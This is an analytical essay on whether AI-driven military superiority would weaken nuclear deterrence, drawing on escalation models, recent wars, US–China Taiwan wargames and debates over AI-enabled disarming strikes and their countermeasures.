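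If AGI gave the United States overwhelming conventional superiority, its rivals would probably rely more on the threat of using nuclear weapons first. China has promised since 1964 never to do so, but some Chinese analysts already suggest that it might break the promise if it were losing a war over Taiwan. Each improvement in the stronger side's conventional forces could make its opponent more willing to use nuclear weapons.

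### How much risk is victory worth?

Suppose an attacker wants a prize worth V = 10. Nuclear retaliation would cost it D = 1,000, and failing without a nuclear war would cost it nothing. Let w be its chance of winning if the war stays conventional and r the risk that it turns nuclear. Attacking is worthwhile if

(1 − r)wV − rD > 0, or r < wV / (wV + D).

| Chance of conventional victory (w) | Cost of nuclear retaliation (D) | Highest risk worth taking (r) |
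|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 100 | 5.7% |
| 95% | 100 | 8.7% |

Even an extraordinary military improvement, from a 60 to a 95 percent chance of victory, would raise the tolerable risk only from about 0.6 to 0.9 percent. Certain victory would raise it only to 1 percent. Cutting the damage from retaliation by nine-tenths would raise it far more.

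The model understates the value of a better army because it assigns no loss to a conventional defeat. If defeat carried a loss of 5, the tolerable risk would be about 0.4 percent with a 60 percent chance of victory and 0.9 percent with a 95 percent chance. The better army would then more than double the tolerable risk, but that risk would still be below 1 percent. The model also assigns the same loss to every nuclear war, although a real one might involve one weapon fired at sea or several hundred fired at cities.

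The least realistic assumption is that the risk of escalation doesn't depend on how badly the loser is losing. NATO, Pakistan and Russia all threatened to use nuclear weapons precisely because they might lose. Suppose instead that the defender uses nuclear weapons only if it is losing, and then with probability e. The attacker's average gain becomes

w[(1 − e)V − eD].

Here w, the chance of victory, multiplies every term, so raising it can't turn a bad gamble into a good one. The attack is worthwhile only if e is below V / (V + D), which is about 1 percent, however good the attacker's army is. If e is 5 percent, the attacker loses 24 on average with a 60 percent chance of victory and 38 with a 95 percent chance, because a better army drives the defender to desperation more often.

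If e is only half a percent, the same improvement raises the attacker's average gain from about 3 to 4.7. The risk might be that low in a fight over a mountain ridge, which the loser can give up without risking its government or its existence. A conventional advantage is therefore useful only if the attacker can keep e low by taking little and leaving the loser a tolerable way out. But the attacker has to guess e, and an error of one percentage point can make a disastrous war look sensible.

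### Wars involving nuclear states

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, despite its presumed nuclear weapons, to recover land it had occupied since 1967. Egypt crossed the Suez Canal but at first advanced only a few miles into the Sinai desert. President Sadat wanted to restart diplomacy, and his army lacked the strength to reach Israel's cities. Fear of nuclear weapons may have contributed to the limited plan, but so did the short range of the anti-aircraft missiles protecting Egyptian troops. Although Israel counterattacked and surrounded an Egyptian army, it agreed to return the whole Sinai in a peace treaty signed in 1979.

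Britain's nuclear weapons didn't prevent the Falklands war, which also stayed limited. Argentine aircraft sank four British destroyers and frigates, but Britain didn't bomb the Argentine mainland, even with conventional weapons. Conventional forces decided the war, much as Bowen's theory about peripheral interests would predict.

Kargil is the standard example of the stability-instability paradox. Early in 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers posing as militants occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India ordered its forces not to cross that line. Its infantry had to attack uphill, often at night, and more than 500 Indian soldiers died. India had recovered nearly all the positions by late July, with Pakistan under heavy American pressure to withdraw.

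Pakistan's nuclear weapons may have encouraged it to start the Kargil war and India to keep it small. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* counts Kargil as an example of restraint between nuclear powers, but India also had another reason to hold back, since staying on its own side of the Line of Control helped it win American support. In such a limited war, India couldn't use much of its overall advantage in troops and aircraft, which would have been more useful in a wider one.

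India was less restrained in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India fired missiles at nine sites, some in Punjab, Pakistan's most important province. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, though the two governments still dispute how many. Both sides then attacked with drones and missiles. By the time the fighting stopped on 10 May, India had struck air bases across Pakistan, including one near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

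Nuclear weapons did not prevent India's deepest strikes on Pakistan since 1971, but neither army invaded and the fighting lasted only four days. Long-range weapons let India punish Pakistan without approaching Kidwai's nuclear threshold for lost territory, and AI could make such strikes more accurate and more tempting. But these strikes could approach his threshold for a damaged air force much faster, and Pakistan may mistake a missile aimed at a runway for an attack on the nuclear command next to it.

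Ukraine has tested Russia's threats more directly, by defeating its army on land that Russia claimed as its own. In September 2022 Russia announced that it had annexed the Ukrainian region of Kherson, and President Putin said he would defend Russian territory by all available means. Matthew Cancian (2025), in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, writes that Russia seemed on the verge of using nuclear weapons that October as its army suffered heavy defeats. In November Russia abandoned the city of Kherson without using nuclear weapons.

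Ukraine went further in August 2024, when its army entered Russia's Kursk region and took roughly 1,000 square kilometres within a few weeks. A country without nuclear weapons was occupying part of the largest nuclear power's territory. Russia moved troops to the region, brought in thousands of North Korean soldiers and recovered most of the land by the following spring. It did not have to hurry, because the Ukrainians were nowhere near Moscow and had too few troops to get there.

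Russian threats had more effect on the West than on Ukraine. On the first day of the invasion, Putin warned outsiders of consequences they had never seen in their history, and NATO kept its own troops and aircraft out of the war. Russia repeatedly threatened nuclear use, although Goldstein and Salib say that nuclear powers generally don't do so in proxy wars. Western governments hesitated for months before supplying tanks, fighters and long-range missiles. In November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia, and Russia responded by adopting a new doctrine and firing a new missile at Ukraine without a nuclear warhead. The threats delayed Western aid, but it is harder to show that they stopped NATO from joining the war, since most of its members didn't want to fight Russia anyway.

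In all these wars, the nuclear power could lose the disputed territory and survive. None shows what a nuclear-armed government would do if its army collapsed and it expected to fall from power.

### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan might come closer to that situation. China claims the island and hasn't ruled out taking it by force. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan and deliberately leaves open whether it would, though it insists that any change in the island's status be peaceful. Many analysts think China cares more than the United States does, because a failed invasion could threaten the Communist Party's rule. Americans who favour intervention reply that losing Taiwan would frighten Japan and other allies and weaken the United States throughout Asia.

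Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, warned in 2021 that China might use local conventional superiority to seize Taiwan before anyone could stop it. *Threading the Needle* (2025) quotes his argument that Beijing might expect others to find the seizure too difficult, costly and risky to reverse. A Chinese lead in AI-assisted targeting would make a quick seizure easier, while an American lead might convince Chinese leaders that it was impossible.

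A team from CSIS and MIT simulated such a war 15 times for *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* (Cancian and Heginbotham). The games were set in 2028, and American intelligence officials played China. The invasion usually began well for China, but between the third and fifth weeks China lost so many landing ships that its troops on Taiwan ran short of supplies.

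| How the game ended | Number of games |
|---|---|
| China withdrew its troops from Taiwan in stages | 5 |
| A ceasefire left China with an enclave on Taiwan | 5 |
| Nuclear war killed millions of people | 3 |
| The Chinese troops were defeated and Taiwan stayed as it was | 1 |
| The players reached no settlement | 1 |

Neither side won completely in any game. According to the full report, *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024), China's forces faced defeat in 12 games, and in seven of those its players used nuclear weapons, typically 12 to 30, to try to rescue the invasion.

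- In two games they gave up and accepted a Chinese enclave.
- In one they attacked China's nuclear forces, but enough missiles survived for China to retaliate and keep an enclave.
- In three they hit cities or targets inside cities, and a global nuclear war followed.
- In one they fired fewer than ten weapons at the Chinese troops on Taiwan, and both sides accepted a return to the situation before the war.

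These results suggest that the risk of escalation depends on who is losing. The better the Americans did against the landing ships, the closer China came to the point where its players often used nuclear weapons. Other supposed triggers mattered less. Conventional strikes on the Chinese mainland didn't provoke a nuclear response in these games, and China's players didn't care whether the United States could hit them with 300 warheads or 1,000. Two China teams opened the war with a high-altitude nuclear explosion meant to damage electronics, and both games continued as conventional wars until the invasion began to fail.

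Seven out of 12 isn't an estimate of what would happen in a real war, because the players acted as military commanders and the designers deliberately left out most of the politics. A Chinese president might be more cautious than his generals, or less cautious if he feared for his own position. In five of the 12 games, China's players faced defeat and didn't use nuclear weapons to avoid it. The game's assumptions about conventional combat also made early Chinese success and later failure likely, so the results are less informative about a war that China was winning.

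*Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) describes a single exercise, run for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, in which 15 players simulated a war between the United States and China in 2030. The American players crippled the Chinese navy but couldn't dislodge the troops who had already landed on Taiwan. As they ran out of guided weapons and jet fuel, they became the first to use nuclear weapons, striking Chinese airfields, some of them on the mainland. The Chinese players hadn't seriously considered using nuclear weapons first because they were winning. They said afterwards that they wouldn't have surrendered and might have set off nuclear weapons above air bases in the United States.

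In both studies, players who thought they were losing were the most likely to use nuclear weapons, whichever country they represented. In the one CSIS game in which an American team used nuclear weapons first, the team had mistaken heavy early losses for defeat. After the Heritage exercise, every player agreed that first use could be justified if their side was about to lose a regional war.

Keay and Peters think the United States needs a wider range of short-range nuclear weapons to deter China. Cancian disagrees. He says that American players never lacked a suitable nuclear weapon and that the money would be better spent on bombers, submarines and anti-ship missiles. His conclusion rests on more games, while the Heritage exercise shows what might happen if those conventional forces weren't enough.

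Results from other games differ on where the thresholds for nuclear use are. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report* describes a game in which both China teams threatened nuclear use early to keep the United States out, and one of them hit Guam with a low-yield weapon after attacks on the Chinese mainland. This conflicts with the CSIS finding that attacks on the mainland were fairly safe. In two exercises about a long war over Taiwan, CNAS (2024) found that limited nuclear use became attractive to China and hard for the United States to manage, but that an exchange of smaller nuclear weapons would not necessarily lead to general nuclear war.

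None of these scenarios involved AGI, but they suggest how it might matter. If the United States could sink the landing ships in three days instead of three weeks, fewer Chinese troops would be ashore and Chinese leaders would have less to rescue. But they would also have much less time to accept that the invasion had failed and look for a way out. If they expected this result, they might never invade, and the American conventional advantage would have prevented a war.

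The CSIS team thinks that once a war had started, diplomacy would do more than nuclear threats to keep a losing China from using nuclear weapons. It recommends that the United States and its allies prepare face-saving terms that would let China end the war while Taiwan kept its autonomy. A side with much better AI might be tempted to refuse such terms because it could destroy the remaining Chinese troops. In the games, the danger of nuclear war was greatest when those troops faced destruction.

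## Could the same scouting and strike disarm a nuclear power?

A nuclear-armed country that loses a conventional war can still threaten its enemy's cities. It would lose that ability if the enemy destroyed its nuclear weapons before launch and shot down any that survived. Subnuclear dominance would then become what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, and the leading country could treat a nuclear power much as the coalition treated Iraq in 1991.

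Goldstein and Salib think whether AGI threatens nuclear deterrence matters more than who gets AGI first. They argue that the winner of the race won't rule the world if deterrence remains intact. But if AGI threatens deterrence, they expect grave danger whoever wins, because frightened governments would take huge risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

Strategists call an attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate a "splendid first strike". *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025), a republished *Foreign Affairs* article, describes three ways AI might make such a strike more feasible. AI could help an attacker find and destroy the victim's nuclear weapons, stop launch orders from reaching them, or intercept them in flight. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubt that any of these will work well enough.

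### Accuracy and sensing

Countries protect their nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, by moving and hiding them, and by having a lot of them. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology is undermining the first two methods. The third has also weakened, because the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals since the Cold War.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their article for *International Security*, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who wanted to be 99 percent sure of destroying one silo would have needed 49 of the old warheads but only two of the new ones. They conclude that a plausible strike could eliminate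 as many as 200 hardened silos.

Mobile launchers are harder to attack because the attacker has to find them first. The coalition struggled to find Iraq's in 1991, but the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and AI to search the data they collect. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, Winter-Levy called finding the launchers a classic pattern-recognition problem. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training the software.

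Submarines are the hardest to find. Some analysts think AI could make the oceans "transparent" by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. Shanahan, a retired American general who once oversaw the Maven project, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a system that could reliably find submarines might make a country less confident that it could retaliate. The United States would have particular reason to worry, because it keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does.

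Lieber and Press expect weaker countries with small arsenals to have the most trouble protecting them. Critics dispute even this, objecting in a letter published by the American Physical Society (APS) that Lieber and Press describe better sensors without properly comparing them with better ways to hide, such as jamming and anti-satellite weapons. The objection matters less for silos, which can't hide, but a government that sees an attack coming can launch its missiles before their silos are hit.

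### Would AI make it affordable?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s. Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks cost has protected nuclear arsenals more than physics has, because nobody has been able to afford enough satellites, underwater drones and interceptors for such a strike. He thinks that if AI did most of the engineering, management and paperwork, the leader's costs could fall about tenfold while its rivals' costs stayed the same.

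His evidence comes from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. AI could do much of that work, but even if it did all of it for free, the companies would still have to pay the other 31 to 51 percent, so their products would be only two or three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent.

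Pimpale replies that production also includes a lot of office work, and that components would get cheaper. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. He says the price is high partly because manufacturers make so few of them. But a country that ordered tens of thousands would save much of that money even without AI, and so would its rival.

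AI's effect on missile defence depends on how much each side must spend to offset the other's latest purchase. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence soon runs out of money. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defence wins easily. That is a hundredfold reduction, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

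Decoys could erase the defender's cost advantage even if interceptors fell to $100,000 each. Suppose the rival adds ten $10,000 decoys to each $1 million missile, and the defence can't tell them from the warhead. The missile and its decoys would cost $1.1 million, the same as the 11 interceptors needed to stop them all. Better AI might learn to recognise the decoys, but there would be little data to train it on, because rivals keep their decoys secret and could make their missile tests deliberately misleading.

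In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, Pimpale says missile defence makes the scheme viable, because even a well-executed strike would probably miss some weapons. He counts 44 American interceptors and gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at every incoming warhead, it would have about a 96 percent chance of stopping each one, but there would be enough interceptors for only 11 warheads.

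He therefore imagines a constellation of about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The number is so large because satellites keep moving, and at any moment most are over the wrong part of the Earth. The interceptors would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each, or $10 billion at $100,000 each, so his conclusion depends heavily on how far prices fall. For comparison, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and still stop only an arsenal like North Korea's.

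Pimpale assesses whether a disarming strike is technically feasible, not whether a government would attempt one. He also thinks the rival might give in without a war if the leading country's superiority were obvious enough.

### Three hundred targets

Suppose an attacker has to destroy a total of 300 silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. If it has a probability p of destroying each target, and the results are independent, its chance of destroying them all is p³⁰⁰. On average, 300 × (1 − p) targets survive.

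| Chance of destroying each target | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Almost zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.98% | About 0.05 | 95% |

A force with a 99 percent chance of destroying each target would be extremely effective in any conventional war, but here it would leave at least one target intact 19 times out of 20. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying every target, the attacker could fail no more than about once in 6,000 attempts.

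Every step of the kill chain also has to work. If finding, tracking, hitting and destroying a target each succeed 99.5 percent of the time, the attacker destroys about 98 percent of its targets and six survive on average. Some survivors may carry far more weapons than others. A bomber might carry a handful, but Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Real failures often have a common cause. Suppose the attacker still has a 99 percent chance against each target, but the only thing that can go wrong is a single fault in its targeting software, which would make every attack fail. The average number of survivors is still three, but the chance of destroying everything is now 99 percent instead of 5 percent, and the other 1 percent of the time all 300 targets survive. So the table may greatly understate the chances of both a perfect strike and a total failure.

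A shared fault also limits what the attacker can gain from better missiles. Suppose the attacker has a 99.98 percent chance of destroying each target, but there is a one in ten chance that the victim has a kind of decoy the attacker's software has never seen. The chance of complete success falls from 95 percent to about 86 percent, and better missiles cannot raise it above 90 percent.

The victim's weapons may share a flaw too. If all 300 get their launch orders through the same software, one hole in it might let an attacker disable them all, and building more missiles wouldn't help. This makes cyberattacks on command systems a serious threat. The best protection is to use different kinds of systems. If three systems have nothing in common and an attacker has an even chance of disabling each, the chance of disabling all three is only one in eight.

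The attacker would also have to know how reliable its forces were. It would need about 17,500 successful tests in a row to show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that it could destroy each target 99.98 percent of the time. It could not practise on the enemy's submarines, and tests against its own would miss any tricks the enemy had kept secret.

One of Fearon's main arguments in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues is that a disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse together. He doesn't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chances of success. Cyberattacks have the same problem, because testing malware on a rival's real command network might look like the start of a nuclear war.

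Lalwani asks how a president would react to being told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To act on that, the president would have to order the launch of hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons, knowing that one mistake might lead to the loss of several American cities.

### What could the rival do about it?

Fearon compares some speculation about AGI to Calvinball, the *Calvin and Hobbes* game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, discussing defences is pointless. He therefore asks what a rival could do against an AGI that is extremely capable but can't control people's minds, and he finds many options.

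A submarine is easy to destroy once the attacker knows where it is, but the search area may cover tens of millions of square miles. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and the ocean is full of noise. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have collided underwater. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick's judgment that ballistic missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. A country that feared its submarines would become easy to find could also broadcast recordings of them from decoys, or keep the real ones close to home. Fearon relays a suggestion to put the submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships and submarines can't follow.

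The Cold War gives some support to both sides. Lieber and Press point out that at times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Winter-Levy agrees that the United States was good at this from the 1960s to the 1980s, because Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean, but he says it never came close to being able to carry out a splendid first strike. Soviet forces had been more exposed than people assumed, and the Soviet Union took years to fix the problem by building quieter submarines and keeping many of them near its own coast.

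On land, a country can use simple countermeasures, such as covering roads with netting, building dummy launchers, or making the real ones drive faster and transmit less. These measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's. Fearon also cites Geist's view that decoys and AI-assisted deception could make the search for launchers as difficult as the defender liked. Geist's argument that no computer can be sure of matching up data from different sensors applies fully to this search.

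Nuclear command systems have backups. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that China, Russia and the United States have bunkers about 700 metres down in solid rock, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" with the prime minister's instructions in case Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if its leaders were dead. So a cyberattack that stopped a government from giving orders might only delay its response, though the delay could still help an attacker who used it to destroy the weapons.

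Even a perfect missile defence might not be enough, because there are other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. Fearon also mentions nuclear devices smuggled into the attacker's country in advance, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Better AI might catch more smugglers, but he doubts a government could ever be sure it had caught them all.

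These arguments assume that the rival has time to respond. Winter-Levy says the result depends on whether the leader turns AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals adapt. Large projects would give some warning, since nobody could launch 100,000 interceptors or fill the ocean with sensors in secret, but better software for analysing data that a country already collects might give no warning. A rival could therefore be vulnerable for months before it knew.

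Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare for a disarming strike. A new missile submarine can take longer than that to build, but netting, decoys and tunnels take much less time. He accepts that rivals could build some countermeasures quickly, and that the ability to retaliate tends to be easier to preserve than to remove. But he thinks the leader's AI would find ways to defeat those countermeasures faster than the rival could invent new ones. Even if the AI did, and factories could produce what it designed quickly enough, the leader would have to rely on each design in a war without having tested it realistically.

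### How few surviving weapons are enough?

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a country might think very differently about a war if it could destroy 295 of its enemy's 300 missiles, because five nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe but 300 could end the country.

Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought about a strike that destroys only part of an arsenal. Many academics say the exact number of weapons destroyed hardly matters unless the attacker can get close to destroying them all. If even a tenth of Russia's weapons got through, the United States would be devastated, so they see little sense in speaking of winning. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They also think a country that can limit its losses can make more believable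 threats.

Lower expected losses would make a country somewhat more willing to take risks in a crisis, but how much it gains depends on its goals. A government that thinks it is about to lose a nuclear war anyway may want to save as many cities as it can, whereas one considering an invasion of Taiwan or North Korea can avoid losing any by not invading.

NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic view that an arsenal can strongly deter an attack even if it might not survive one. If an attack had a 95 percent chance of destroying the whole arsenal and a 5 percent chance of leading to the loss of three of the attacker's cities, few governments would take that risk for an ordinary political aim.

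The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is probably the best historical evidence. The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, and the Soviet missiles in Cuba were few, recently installed and within easy reach of American aircraft. On 21 October General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Kennedy that the military could destroy at best 90 percent of the known missiles. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, partly because a strike could not be counted on to destroy every missile and partly for other reasons, including the danger to Berlin.

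The United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union either. Winter-Levy gives several reasons, including ethics, public opinion and reluctance to start another war. He adds that technological dominance doesn't always produce obedience, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Those examples are less convincing here, because the United States never threatened either enemy with annihilation. A country that could credibly threaten to annihilate a disarmed rival would have far more influence over it than the United States had in Afghanistan.

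A leader could also misjudge how many losses its opponent would accept. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to lose a city or two. If so, an arsenal that deters a democracy in peacetime might not deter a dictator who expects to lose power.

### The dangers of partial success

AI that could destroy 80 percent of a rival's nuclear weapons would not make it safe to attack that rival. But the rival would probably still respond to this capability, and many of its possible responses are dangerous.

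The simplest response is to build more weapons. If each target has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, doubling the number of targets from 300 to 600 raises the average number of survivors from three to six and cuts the attacker's chance of destroying them all from 5 percent to about a quarter of 1 percent. China may already be responding this way. The Pentagon put China's warhead stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and above 600 in 2024, and China has dug more than 300 new missile silos. Nobody outside its government knows exactly why, but the accuracy of American weapons and American missile defence are likely reasons.

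According to International Security's summary, Lieber and Press think further nuclear arms cuts could make a disarming strike easier. Agreements that cut only nuclear weapons reduce the number of targets, while the conventional missiles, sensors and cyberweapons that could be used against those targets keep improving. Lieber and Press also want the United States to improve its ability to carry out such a strike, which would give China and Russia another reason to expand their arsenals.

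Pimpale suggests a treaty to limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. But he sees little reason for the leading country to sign if only its rival benefits. The leading country would benefit too if the treaty kept its rival from adopting a more dangerous posture, though it would be harder to persuade its voters of that.

A rival could also plan to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack. This keeps them from being destroyed on the ground, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had set off the satellites' launch detectors. Petrov had some time to think, and he knew that a real attack would probably involve far more than five missiles.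 An officer who believed that AI had made small, precise strikes possible might be less sure that such a warning was false.

A government that fears losing contact with its forces might let lower-ranking officers launch missiles, or automate retaliation. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that countries are more likely to accept risky automation when they doubt their ability to retaliate. The country with the weakest AI might therefore have the most reason to automate control of its nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib even imagine a weak state that threatens to set off a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could stop, in the hope of causing a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that would harm everyone.

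Small precautions also carry risks. A launcher that drives faster to avoid satellites is more likely to crash. One that keeps radio silence is harder to find, but its own government may be unable to stop it from firing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about countries with less money and experience, such as India and Pakistan.

Even a partial ability to disarm an enemy could create pressure to strike first in a crisis. Suppose a country would suffer 1,000 units of damage if its enemy struck first, 950 if it struck first itself, and none if neither attacked. Striking first makes sense only if it is more than 95 percent sure that the enemy is about to attack. If AI reduced the damage it would suffer after striking first to 300, that threshold would fall to 30 percent. The enemy could work this out and become more nervous. It might send its mobile launchers and submarines out of their bases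 to protect them, which the first country might take as preparation for an attack.

Fearon considers this kind of mutual fear more dangerous than a calculated decision to disarm a rival. He thinks few leaders would see enough advantage in a planned first strike to justify the risk. But in a crisis, a government may believe war is coming anyway, and it then weighs striking first against being attacked rather than against peace.

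### Nuclear forces in a conventional war

A country might also weaken its enemy's nuclear forces while fighting a conventional war. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls the links between conventional and nuclear forces "entanglement". The same missile may carry either kind of warhead, the same satellite may warn of either kind of attack, and conventional weapons can destroy nuclear ones.

China's DF-26, for example, is a mobile missile that can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to destroy the conventional ones before they hit its bases and ships. Suppose China has 100 such launchers, 20 of them with nuclear warheads, and American forces can't tell which are which. If they destroy half the launchers, they will accidentally destroy about ten of the nuclear ones. Chinese leaders would see their nuclear arsenal shrinking and couldn't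 be sure it was an accident.

Better AI could ease or worsen this problem. It might identify the nuclear launchers so that American forces could avoid them. But a disarming strike would need a system that can find and identify every nuclear launcher, so China might fear that ability more than accidental strikes on its launchers. American weapons intended for another country can also alarm China. The Carnegie Endowment warns that new American ways to threaten North Korea's mobile nuclear weapons would probably unsettle relations with China.

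A leading country would find it difficult to avoid the problem by giving up counterforce, because conventional war requires the same sensors and precise weapons. Lieber and Press expect the United States to keep improving both, whatever it decides about nuclear strategy. A rival has to judge what those forces could do to it, so a promise not to use them that way may not be very reassuring.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons with AI-generated target lists could hit nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. It counts India's May 2025 attack on Pakistan as such a strike, though it provoked no nuclear response.

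On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched 117 small drones at several Russian air bases that housed long-range bombers. Its security service had smuggled the drones deep into Russia in lorries. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, and about ten of those destroyed. The bombers were a legitimate target in a conventional war because Russia was using them to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, but they were also part of Russia's nuclear forces.

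The attack shows how cheap the tools for such strikes have become. Drones that cost perhaps a few thousand dollars each destroyed aircraft that Russia no longer makes. The drones are a crude version of Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized ones. According to Ukrainian officials, software helped some of them stay on course when they lost their radio signal.

But the operation would have failed completely as an attempt to disarm Russia. Ukraine had planned it for 18 months, took Russia by surprise, and attacked aircraft parked in the open at known bases, the easiest nuclear targets in the country. Yet even by Ukraine's own count, it hit only about a third of the cruise missile carriers at the main bases, and it left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched. Fearon and 80,000 Hours's guests suggest that if Ukraine could smuggle more than 100 drones into Russia undetected, a country that had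 lost its missiles might be able to smuggle a nuclear weapon into its attacker's territory.

Russia's published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on important military sites if the damage would undermine its ability to retaliate. Russia responded to Ukraine's June attack on its bombers with heavy conventional bombardments, which is some evidence against the fear that any attack on nuclear forces will start a nuclear war. But Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with, and Russia could still destroy any country it chose. If the United States destroyed the same bombers with better drones, Russian leaders would have to decide within minutes whether it was about to attack their missile silos too.
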